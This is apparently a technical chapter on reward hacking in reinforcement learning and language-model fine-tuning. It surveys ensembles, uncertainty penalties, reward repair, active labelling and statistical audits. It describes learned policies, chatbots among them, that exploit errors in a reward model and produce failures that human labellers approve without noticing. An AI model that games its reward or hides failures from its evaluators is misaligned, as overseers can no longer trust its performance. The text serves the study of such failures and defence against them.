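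Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only the errors they don't share. The members usually learn from the same labels and often start from the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models tended to favour the same answers when they shared pretraining, so an ensemble that varies only the later training would miss some of the error. Varying the pretraining as well exposes more of it but takes far more compute, and all the members still learn from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

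Suppose the members of an ensemble share an error with a standard deviation of 1 on uncovered routes, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging many members removes the independent errors, but the average is still off by about 1. The members' scores have a spread of only about 0.5, because the spread leaves out the shared error, however many members there are. The ensemble therefore underestimates its uncertainty by half, so $k$ has to exceed 5.5.

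Zhang and colleagues checked whether disagreement among reward models tracked real error. They trained a chatbot against a proxy reward model and compared the proxy's scores with those of a larger gold model. Disagreement among three reward models with 3 billion parameters was only weakly correlated with the gap between proxy and gold scores, and on a summarization task the correlation was negative. Three models with 7 billion parameters did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller models were worse at learning the preferences, so this result isn't direct evidence of shared errors.

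### Uncertainty from a single reward model

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues compute uncertainty from one reward model's own features, the list of numbers $e$ from which its last layer calculates the score. They define

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the labelled answers, $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall scale. The uncertainty is small if the labels contain many answers with similar features. For example, take two features and $\lambda = 1$. If 999 labelled answers have the features (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), then $U$ is $0.03b$ for another answer of the common kind and $0.71b$ for another of the rare kind. But if the features don't register a difference, such as whether a robot still has its box, the unfamiliar case counts as familiar.

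Their training method then looks for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, which is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Suppose the weight on answer length could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a chatbot gives long answers (+1) half the time and short ones (−1) the other half. Separate penalties subtract 1 from both kinds of answer. But a single weight that lowers the score of one kind raises the score of the other by the same amount, so the policy's average score doesn't change.

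On the summarization task, this method won 75% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 18%, as judged by GPT-4 and people. But the method also measures rewards relative to a set of good reference answers, much like the baseline in Lavaland. Against ordinary training that used the same reference answers, it won 55% and lost 39%. So caution helped, but a good part of the advantage came from the reference answers.

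Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second network to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train it to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers, and expect it to predict badly on unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. Other researchers have used the same kind of error as a bonus to make agents explore.

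Yu and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of up to 512 answers to questions with known solutions. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct when there were 512 to choose from. The second network was trained only on answers to school maths questions.

| Choice by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
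| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly prevented damage, but choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward was nearly as good on school maths and better on the other two tests. The penalty looked good partly because using the reward without it worked so badly. The experiment also only picks from answers that the language model already gives, so it doesn't show whether a policy in training would learn to produce bad answers that the second network scores as ordinary.

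### Classifiers that can answer "uncertain"

A success classifier could return 50% for images unlike its examples. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) approximates a method that does roughly this. The method scores a new state by fitting the classifier twice, once with the state added to the data as a success and once as a failure. If $p_1$ is the first fit's probability that the state is a success, and $p_0$ the second fit's probability that it is a failure, the score is $p_1/(p_1 + p_0)$. Near a labelled success, the classifier cannot easily fit the "failure" label, so $p_0$ is low and the score is high. Far from all examples, it can fit either label easily, so the score is close to 50%.

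If the classifier treats every state separately, the score has an exact formula,

$$\frac{G + 1}{N + G + 2},$$

where $G$ is the number of times the state appears among the success examples and $N$ is the number of times the policy has visited it. An unseen state scores 1/2, while a state that isn't among the examples and that the policy has visited eight times scores 1/10.

Li and colleagues use this score directly as a reward, which discourages caution. Unvisited states earn more than familiar failures, so the robot seeks them out, and this helped simulated robots find hard-to-reach goals. To encourage caution, one would count a score of 50% as failure. With a threshold of 0.85, as in *PAKT*, an unvisited state would need at least five success examples to earn any reward.

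The formula also gives some protection by counting every state the policy visits as a failure. A state with an undeserved high score loses it as the policy keeps returning, and scores 1% after 98 visits without a matching example. The scores of real successes missing from the examples also gradually fall.

### Safe sets from demonstrations

Another cautious specification accepts only behaviour inside a convex hull of demonstrations. AutoSpec's hulls enclose individual positions, so they can contain an obstacle that the demonstrations went around. A hull of average feature totals avoids this problem if each safety rule limits a weighted sum of those averages.

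Suppose one demonstrated delivery policy averages 10 minutes per trip on main roads and none near schools, and another averages 2 minutes on main roads and 6 near schools. We know that both are acceptable but not what the rules are. If each rule limits a weighted sum of these two times, a policy that averages 6 minutes on main roads and 3 near schools is also acceptable, because its sum is the average of the other two and so is within any limit they both meet. The same is true of every mixture of demonstrated policies.

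There is no such guarantee outside the hull, because for any point there, some linear rule accepts all the demonstrations and rejects that point. A policy with 2 minutes on main roads and 1 near a school fails the test, even though it spends no more time on main roads than either demonstration and much less time near schools than one of them. It fails because nobody has recorded that less time is safer. A designer could enlarge the safe set by adding that assumption by hand. The guarantee also depends on the rules being linear in the recorded features, so it gives no protection against a hazard that those features leave out.

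### Good options that look bad

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two types of reward hacking that sparse data can cause. In Type I, a poor option with few labels looks good by chance, and the policy adopts it. In Type II, a good option with few labels looks bad by chance, and the policy stops choosing it.

They prove that sparse labels can cause either, using problems with three options and rewards between 0 and 1. In their Type I example, people have labelled the best option thoroughly and a bad one hardly at all. DPO and several related methods then have at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, however many comparisons there are. The 10% can be derived by multiplying two probabilities. If each of $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of including the rare option, there is at least a 37% chance that exactly one does,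 and in that comparison people prefer the rare option to one whose reward is 1 higher about 27% of the time. In their Type II example, the starting policy is already the best available, and training has at least a 10% chance of making it more than 0.1 worse.

Both results hold even for χPO at moderate penalty strengths. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because that guarantee assumes the labelled answers came from the reference policy, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian allow them to come from other sources.

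Pessimism addresses Type I by lowering the score of the rare option. It doesn't help with Type II, where the score is already too low, because its guarantee only compares the result with policies that the data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add a rule that gradually adjusts untrustworthy labels until they stop affecting training, so the starting policy's behaviour stays mostly unchanged in those cases. Their combined method beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers. That test measures general quality, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less reward hacking.

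### A reported paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. "Conservative" here means staying close to a reference policy, not giving uncertain answers low scores. They trained copies of a language model with DPO at penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each copy further against the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on school maths. To measure damage, they added up how far the learned reward exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most conservative copy did worst.

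This is weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance, and the paper reports no error bars. The same penalty strength also affects the later training, so the copies didn't differ only in how they started. The measure also looks unstable. For the least conservative copy, the gap fell to about minus 3 million at one point, which the measure excludes because it counts only positive gaps.

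The proposed explanation doesn't fit the data well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and moves them away from the kinds of answers the reward models were trained to judge. But the three copies' answers were almost equally varied by the paper's main measure, and the most conservative copy's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. Sahoo and colleagues also offer a proof that a stronger penalty reduces variety, but the derivation shows the opposite.

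The later training used the plain average of the reward models' scores and subtracted nothing for disagreement, so the result isn't evidence against pessimistic scoring. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. The reward models were trained on general chat data but then scored maths answers, so a policy could stay close to the reference policy and still be far from the labelled data.

### The price of caution

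A cautious specification can't distinguish a bad route from a good one when nobody has labelled either. An uncovered route worth 2 typically scores 2, which falls to −1 at $k = 3$, while the best covered route keeps its score of 0.7. The robot would prefer the uncovered route only if that route's score were at least 1.7 too high, which has about a 4.5% chance of happening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about Lavaland, where a risk-averse robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava.

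Whether caution helps depends on how common good unlabelled behaviour is. If one of the 900 uncovered routes is worth 2 and the rest are worthless, a robot that maximizes the raw score finds the good one about 13% of the time and averages 0.25, while a cautious robot with $k = 4$ averages about 1. If ten of the 900 are worth 2, the incautious robot takes one of them about 68% of the time and averages about 1.4, which is better than the cautious robot's average of about 1.05.

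How bad a mistake can be also matters. Suppose that each of the other 890 routes causes damage of 10 that the score doesn't include. The incautious robot then averages about −1.8, and the cautious one still averages about 1. Strong caution therefore makes sense for a robot that could injure someone, but much less for software whose worst mistake is a bad summary that somebody can throw away.

The designer usually doesn't know how many good routes are missing from the labels, and a cautious robot won't find out because it avoids the places where it would learn this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer next.

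## Asking for labels on the behaviour the policy produces

A cautious score keeps the delivery robot off good unlabelled routes as well as bad ones. A person who looked at the route the robot chose could tell whether it was good. Suppose somebody labels the chosen route each time training finishes, the designer corrects its score, and the robot trains again. The overrated route drops from 3.2 to 0, and the robot switches to the route with the next-highest score, which is almost certainly worthless too.

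About 143 of the 900 uncovered routes score above 1.0, so labelling the routes the policy chooses takes about 143 labels before the robot settles on the best covered route. Labelling uncovered routes in random order would take about 895, because the last of the 143 would usually turn up near the end. Even when labelling follows the policy, the number of labels needed grows with the number of routes. With a million uncovered routes, nearly 159,000 would score above 1.0.

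Training requires fewer labels if each one corrects more than one route. If the uncovered routes form groups of ten that share the same error, and correcting one route corrects its whole group, about 14 labels are enough.

When errors are independent, the robot's true value stays at 0 through about the first 142 corrections, because every route it moves to is worthless. A designer who watched only the deliveries would probably give up. The chosen route's score is a better measure of progress, since it falls from about 3.2 to 2.3 after 10 labels and to 1.4 after 71.

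### Counting the robot's own states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that gives a robot's success classifier many corrections without asking anyone for more labels. The user provides only examples of success. As Singh and colleagues describe it, training alternates between teaching the classifier to tell those examples from the current policy's behaviour and training the policy to score well on the classifier. If the robot finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state becomes an example of failure and its score falls.

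The classifier's probability that a state $s$ and action $a$ came from the user's examples is

$$\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes that action, and the learned number $f$ serves as the reward. Suppose the policy takes an action half the time and $f = 0$. The classifier then gives a probability of 67%. If training on the robot's own states lowers this to 10%, $f$ has to fall to about −2.9, so the action becomes much less attractive.

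As with MURAL's scores, real successes also count as failures, so a robot that put a book in a slot missing from the examples would lose reward for doing the job properly. VICE therefore needs many examples, usually around 50,000 for tasks with camera images, according to Singh and colleagues. It also needs millions of steps of practice and the action that went with each success, which is awkward for someone who only has photographs.

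Singh and colleagues removed the last two requirements by sampling the missing actions from the current policy and reusing old experience. To reduce the number of examples needed, they had the system ask the user questions.

### Asking about the likeliest successes

At regular intervals, the system takes the states visited since the last question, picks the one that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and asks the user whether it is a success. A more common rule would be to ask about the state where the classifier is least certain.

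The common rule of asking about the most uncertain state does worse here. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a 97% chance of success to a book lying flat on top of the shelf, and 50% to a book pushed halfway into a slot. The common rule requests a label for the half-inserted book, and whatever the user answers, the flat book probably keeps its 97%. The reward is the logarithm of the success probability, so the flat book earns about −0.03 and the half-inserted one about −0.69 before the label, and the robot learns to lay books on top of the shelf. Asking about the highest-rated state instead gets a "no" for the flat book.

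The policy is trained to reach states that the classifier rates as likely successes, so any error it exploits is a false success with a high rating. Uncertain states may matter little to the policy. Most of what a robot does early in training is also plainly a failure, so the user gains little by labelling more of it. Singh and colleagues report that asking about uncertain states didn't work very well, but they give no figures for the comparison. Their own rule can also miss errors, because it selects the highest-rated states and would skip a real success that the classifier rates at 5% while other states score higher.

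When these questions were combined with VICE, a "no" from the user changed nothing, because VICE already counted every state the robot visited as a failure. The "yes" answers helped by adding successes that the original examples lacked.

They tested the methods on a real robot arm with 80 success images per task. Learning to push a mug onto a coaster took 25 label queries and about 90 minutes of training. Draping a cloth over a box took 50 queries and about four hours, and shelving a book took 75 queries and about three hours. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

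| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelve a book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combination clearly did best, and a few dozen answers made the difference on two of the three tasks. But the zeros for the fixed classifier don't prove that the robot gamed it. In a simulated door-opening task, training on the true success signal also failed for four of five random seeds, because a robot that never opens the door gets no information about how to improve. The combined method succeeded nearly every time, so some of its advantage probably comes from giving the robot a smoother score to learn from. The researchers encouraged this smoothness by also training the classifier on blends of images, with labels blended in the same proportions.

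### Repairing a written reward

Many designers already have a written reward that is right about most things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from such a reward, $\hat r$, and learn a correction $g$ from comparisons. Each round of their method, preference-based reward repair, begins by training a policy on $\hat r + g$. The method then samples runs from this policy and a reference policy, collects judgments of which run in each pair is better, and refits $g$ to all the judgments so far.

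Let $D^+$ be the set of answers that agree with the written reward's ranking, and $D^-$ the set of those that don't. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a run $\tau$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2,$$

where $\tau_{\text{better}}$ is the run that the person preferred.

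The first term is the usual one for comparisons, and it is small when the corrected reward predicts people's answers. The second keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third discourages changes to the better run's score on pairs that the written reward ranks incorrectly.

Suppose the reference policy takes a delivery route that scores 0.5, the trained policy takes an overrated route that scores 3.2, and a person prefers the first. To predict that answer with 90% probability, the corrected reward has to put the reference route ahead by about 2.2. Raising the reference route to 5.4 or lowering the overrated one to −1.7 would fit the answer equally well. If the reference route rises to 5.4, the robot will copy the reference policy and ignore the best covered route, which scores only 1.0. If the overrated route falls instead, the reference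 route stays at 0.5 and the best covered route can still win later. The third term favours lowering the overrated route.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the same thing in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The reference policy watered only some of them. Without the two extra terms, the learned correction gave high reward to the places the reference policy visited, and the trained robot went there too and neglected the tomatoes on the other side.

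The extra terms suit a written reward that scores bad behaviour too highly. Since a designer may also have undervalued good behaviour, the researchers divide both weights by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so the terms shrink as the written reward matches more of the answers.

### Four simulated tasks

They tested the method on the tomato grid and three larger simulations.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
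|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Blood glucose | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |

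After two rounds, reward repair beat every alternative on three of the tasks, and on traffic it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. It finished at least level with all of them within the labelling budgets, and beat its reference policy on every task. The alternatives included training on the written reward with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' state-based penalties, which the researchers chose using the true reward. They later ran six more random seeds, for nine in total. On every task except traffic, reward repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative significantly beat it after the first labels came in.

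One alternative also learned a correction to the written reward, but used labels comparing pairs of its own policy's runs, choosing the pairs on which several models disagreed most. It did badly in the tomato grid because the robot went straight to the sprinkler, and the simulated labels favoured runs that happened to water more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that path, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. The labels ranked trips to the sprinkler but gave no information about the tomatoes elsewhere. In reward repair, the reference policy provides other behaviour for comparison. It doesn't have to be good, since an untrained, randomly initialized policy worked about as well in most of the tests.

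The written reward has to be informative. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, the method didn't recover near-optimal behaviour in the tomato grid. Performance there also fell when they doubled the noise in the labels, so that a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

A program with access to the true reward simulated all of these labels, with some random error, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. At a minute per comparison, one round would take a person six hours for traffic and about 104 hours for the pandemic. The pandemic round has 6,241 comparisons because each of 79 runs of one policy is compared with each of 79 runs of the other, so a person might do better to rank the 158 runs. Nobody has shown that people could judge runs like these reliably, which may be difficult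 because a pandemic run contains 192 decisions about restrictions.

New policies trained on the repaired blood-glucose reward got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The extra training may have led to behaviour that no earlier policy had produced and no comparison had covered, but the researchers didn't measure this. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

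### What the proofs cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result about reward repair, under different assumptions. The first is that the total value lost over $T$ rounds of labelling, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. This matches an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues up to a constant factor. With 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round falls to about a tenth.

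This result assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, and that people's answers follow the standard comparison formula. It also requires the algorithm to explore when comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little about the unknown weights. The algorithm must then compare the two plausible policies that would reveal the most. The bound doesn't cover the version used in the four experiments, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy because finding the most informative pair is impractical with a neural reward.

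The researchers tested the exploring version in three random environments with six states each. The losses grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, as predicted. But the researchers had to use a much narrower confidence range than the theorem allows, because the theorem's range is too wide to rule out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

The second result does apply to an algorithm that never explores in this way. Once the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof uses a run's regret, the sum of how far each action falls short of the best one available. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no reference run has less. Every pair of a trained-policy run and a reference run has been labelled, and the repaired reward agrees with all the labels, so the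 trained-policy run also has no more regret than the reference run under the true reward. Averaging over runs gives the result.

The policy has to stop changing because the labels are for runs from the previous round's policy. If training produces a different policy, nobody has compared its runs yet.

The theorem assumes that people judge runs by regret and never make a mistake, that they compare every run either policy could produce, and that training finds the optimum. These assumptions are strong, and the experiments don't satisfy them because they used noisy labels based on total reward. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy. If the reference policy is random, the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy is no worse than random.

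### Labels with explanations

People can make each label more useful by giving a reason for it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method in which the user watches the partly trained agent's highest-scoring runs and marks a stretch of bad behaviour. The user then explains what was wrong by pointing to a feature of the situation or to the actions, or by writing a simple rule. A program generates 10,000 variations of that stretch, keeping whatever the user identified and randomizing the rest. A network learns from these to recognise the behaviour, and training penalizes it more heavily each time the user marks it again.

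In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid, but it lost 1 point for each step forward and none for turning, so it turned on the spot forever. An average of three labelled stretches of behaviour fixed this. In a stock-ordering task, an average of 4.3 were enough to teach the agent not to order more than five times a week. On a simulated highway, teaching the agent not to change lanes too often took about 123, because it could do so in many more ways and the positions and speeds varied continuously.

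Like an answer about a group of ten delivery routes, a reason can correct many related errors at once, but it can also penalize good behaviour. If a user marks a dangerous swerve and gives lane changes as the reason, the penalty may also apply when the car changes lanes to avoid a crash. Gajcin and colleagues replaced the human user with a program that always gave the right explanation, and they chose the strength of the penalty by hand. In the grid, the strongest penalty they tried worked more slowly than a weaker one, probably because it discouraged good actions too.

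### Labelling behaviour before it happens

All these methods let the robot misbehave before anyone corrects it. That may be acceptable when the robot shelves a book badly, but not when it collides with something. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead ask people to label hypothetical runs.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* first trains a model to predict what happens after each action, using random runs or safe demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate hypothetical runs that would be informative to label, and it describes several ways to choose them. Searching for runs that the reward model scores highest exposes reward hacking, much as training a policy would, while searching for those it scores lowest lets people label dangerous states that the robot has never had to enter.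 The robot starts work only after the reward model has learned from these labels.

Imagined runs could also help with underrated behaviour, such as the delivery route that is worth 2 but scores −1. The trained robot doesn't take that route, but a search for low predicted rewards could find it.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. It corrected reward hacking before deployment, and the learned rewards transferred to new starting positions better than those from earlier methods. However, the predictive model also has limited data. A model trained on slow, random driving may predict fast cornering badly, and people would then label skids that could never happen and miss some that could. Predicting how a car moves may be easier than predicting what people want, but the predictions still have to be right in the unfamiliar situations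 that the search for high rewards reaches.

### The final audit

After the last round of training, people can label a fresh set of runs from the finished policy without changing the specification. This audit doesn't require a reward model. It also avoids the problem with held-out accuracy, because the labelled runs come from the policy itself. Places appear in the audit in proportion to how often the policy visits them, so the coverage coefficient is 1.

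If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A policy with a higher failure rate than this would pass the audit less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
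|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The robot that succeeded in all 10 book-shelving trials could therefore still fail about a quarter of the time. If one of 300 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The runs have to be independent, so 300 steps of one long run don't count as 300 runs. They also have to take place in conditions like those the robot will work in, since an audit in summer provides little information about icy roads.

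The limit applies only to the policy that people audited. It no longer holds after retraining, even if the only purpose was to fix a failure that the audit found, because the new policy may do something nobody has seen. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a faulty policy passes. Suppose a designer retrains and runs a new 300-run audit until one comes out clean, and each policy fails 1% of the time. Each audit has about a 5% chance of missing the problem, so after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is about half. A designer who expects up to ten attempts could require about 530 clean runs each time, which keeps the total chance of wrongly accepting such a policy near 5%.

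An audit needs too many runs to be practical for rare disasters. A robot that injures someone once in 10,000 runs will pass a 300-run audit 97% of the time, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. Real runs are also slow and may be dangerous. Imagined runs are faster and safer, but an audit that used them would also depend on the accuracy of the predictive model.

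### Failures that people can't see

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. In the tomato grid, the sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. The simulated labels came from the true reward, so they correctly marked down runs that went to the sprinkler. A person watching through the same camera might have approved those runs, like the judges who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp.

If people notice only a fraction $q$ of failures, an audit that finds none in $n$ runs shows only that the true failure rate is below about $3/(qn)$. For example, if they notice one failure in ten, finding none in 300 runs shows only that the rate is below about 10%. If they can't see some kind of failure at all, no number of runs can put a limit on how often it happens.

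Asking for labels on the policy's behaviour can make this worse, because corrections remove only the failures that the labeller can see. Suppose that 10 of the 143 overrated delivery routes look fine to the labeller. The robot works down the list of scores and, on average, reaches one of these ten after about 12 corrections. The labeller approves the route, which ends the loop. The robot then takes that worthless route every time, and the audit does not detect the problem.

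To catch such failures, the owner of the tomatoes has to check a sample of the runs that people approved against a different kind of evidence, such as readings from a soil moisture sensor. If the readings contradict even a few of those approvals, the audit isn't reliable.

### When the loop can stop

In ITERS, the loop ends when the user is satisfied or the rounds run out. Singh and colleagues continue until the policy settles or the budget runs out. Reward repair's second theorem uses a more precise condition, that the policy stop changing, but a policy can stop changing while it is still much worse than the best one.

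Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this, which can be restated with delivery routes. Suppose the reference policy takes a route worth 0.5. The trained robot takes a route worth 0.6 that scores 0.9 on the written reward, while a route worth 1 scores only 0.8. A person prefers the robot's route to the reference route, and the written reward also ranks it higher, so the method makes no correction. The robot keeps its route, and the comparisons never include the better one. To find it, the designer would have to explore deliberately, for example by sometimes asking about routes that score slightly lower.

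An audit can't detect this problem either, because a mediocre delivery isn't a failure. It can only show that the policy rarely does anything unacceptable, which may be enough for the owner to stop. The owner should choose the acceptable failure rate before seeing the results and finish the planned training before the audit starts, since further training would produce a different policy.

The audit also has to fit into the labelling budget. For the delivery robot, 300 audit runs would take about twice as many labels as the 143 corrections, so a designer who spends the whole budget on corrections will have no way to check the result. If the labels run out before any policy passes, the owner can still use the reference policy, provided someone has audited it too.
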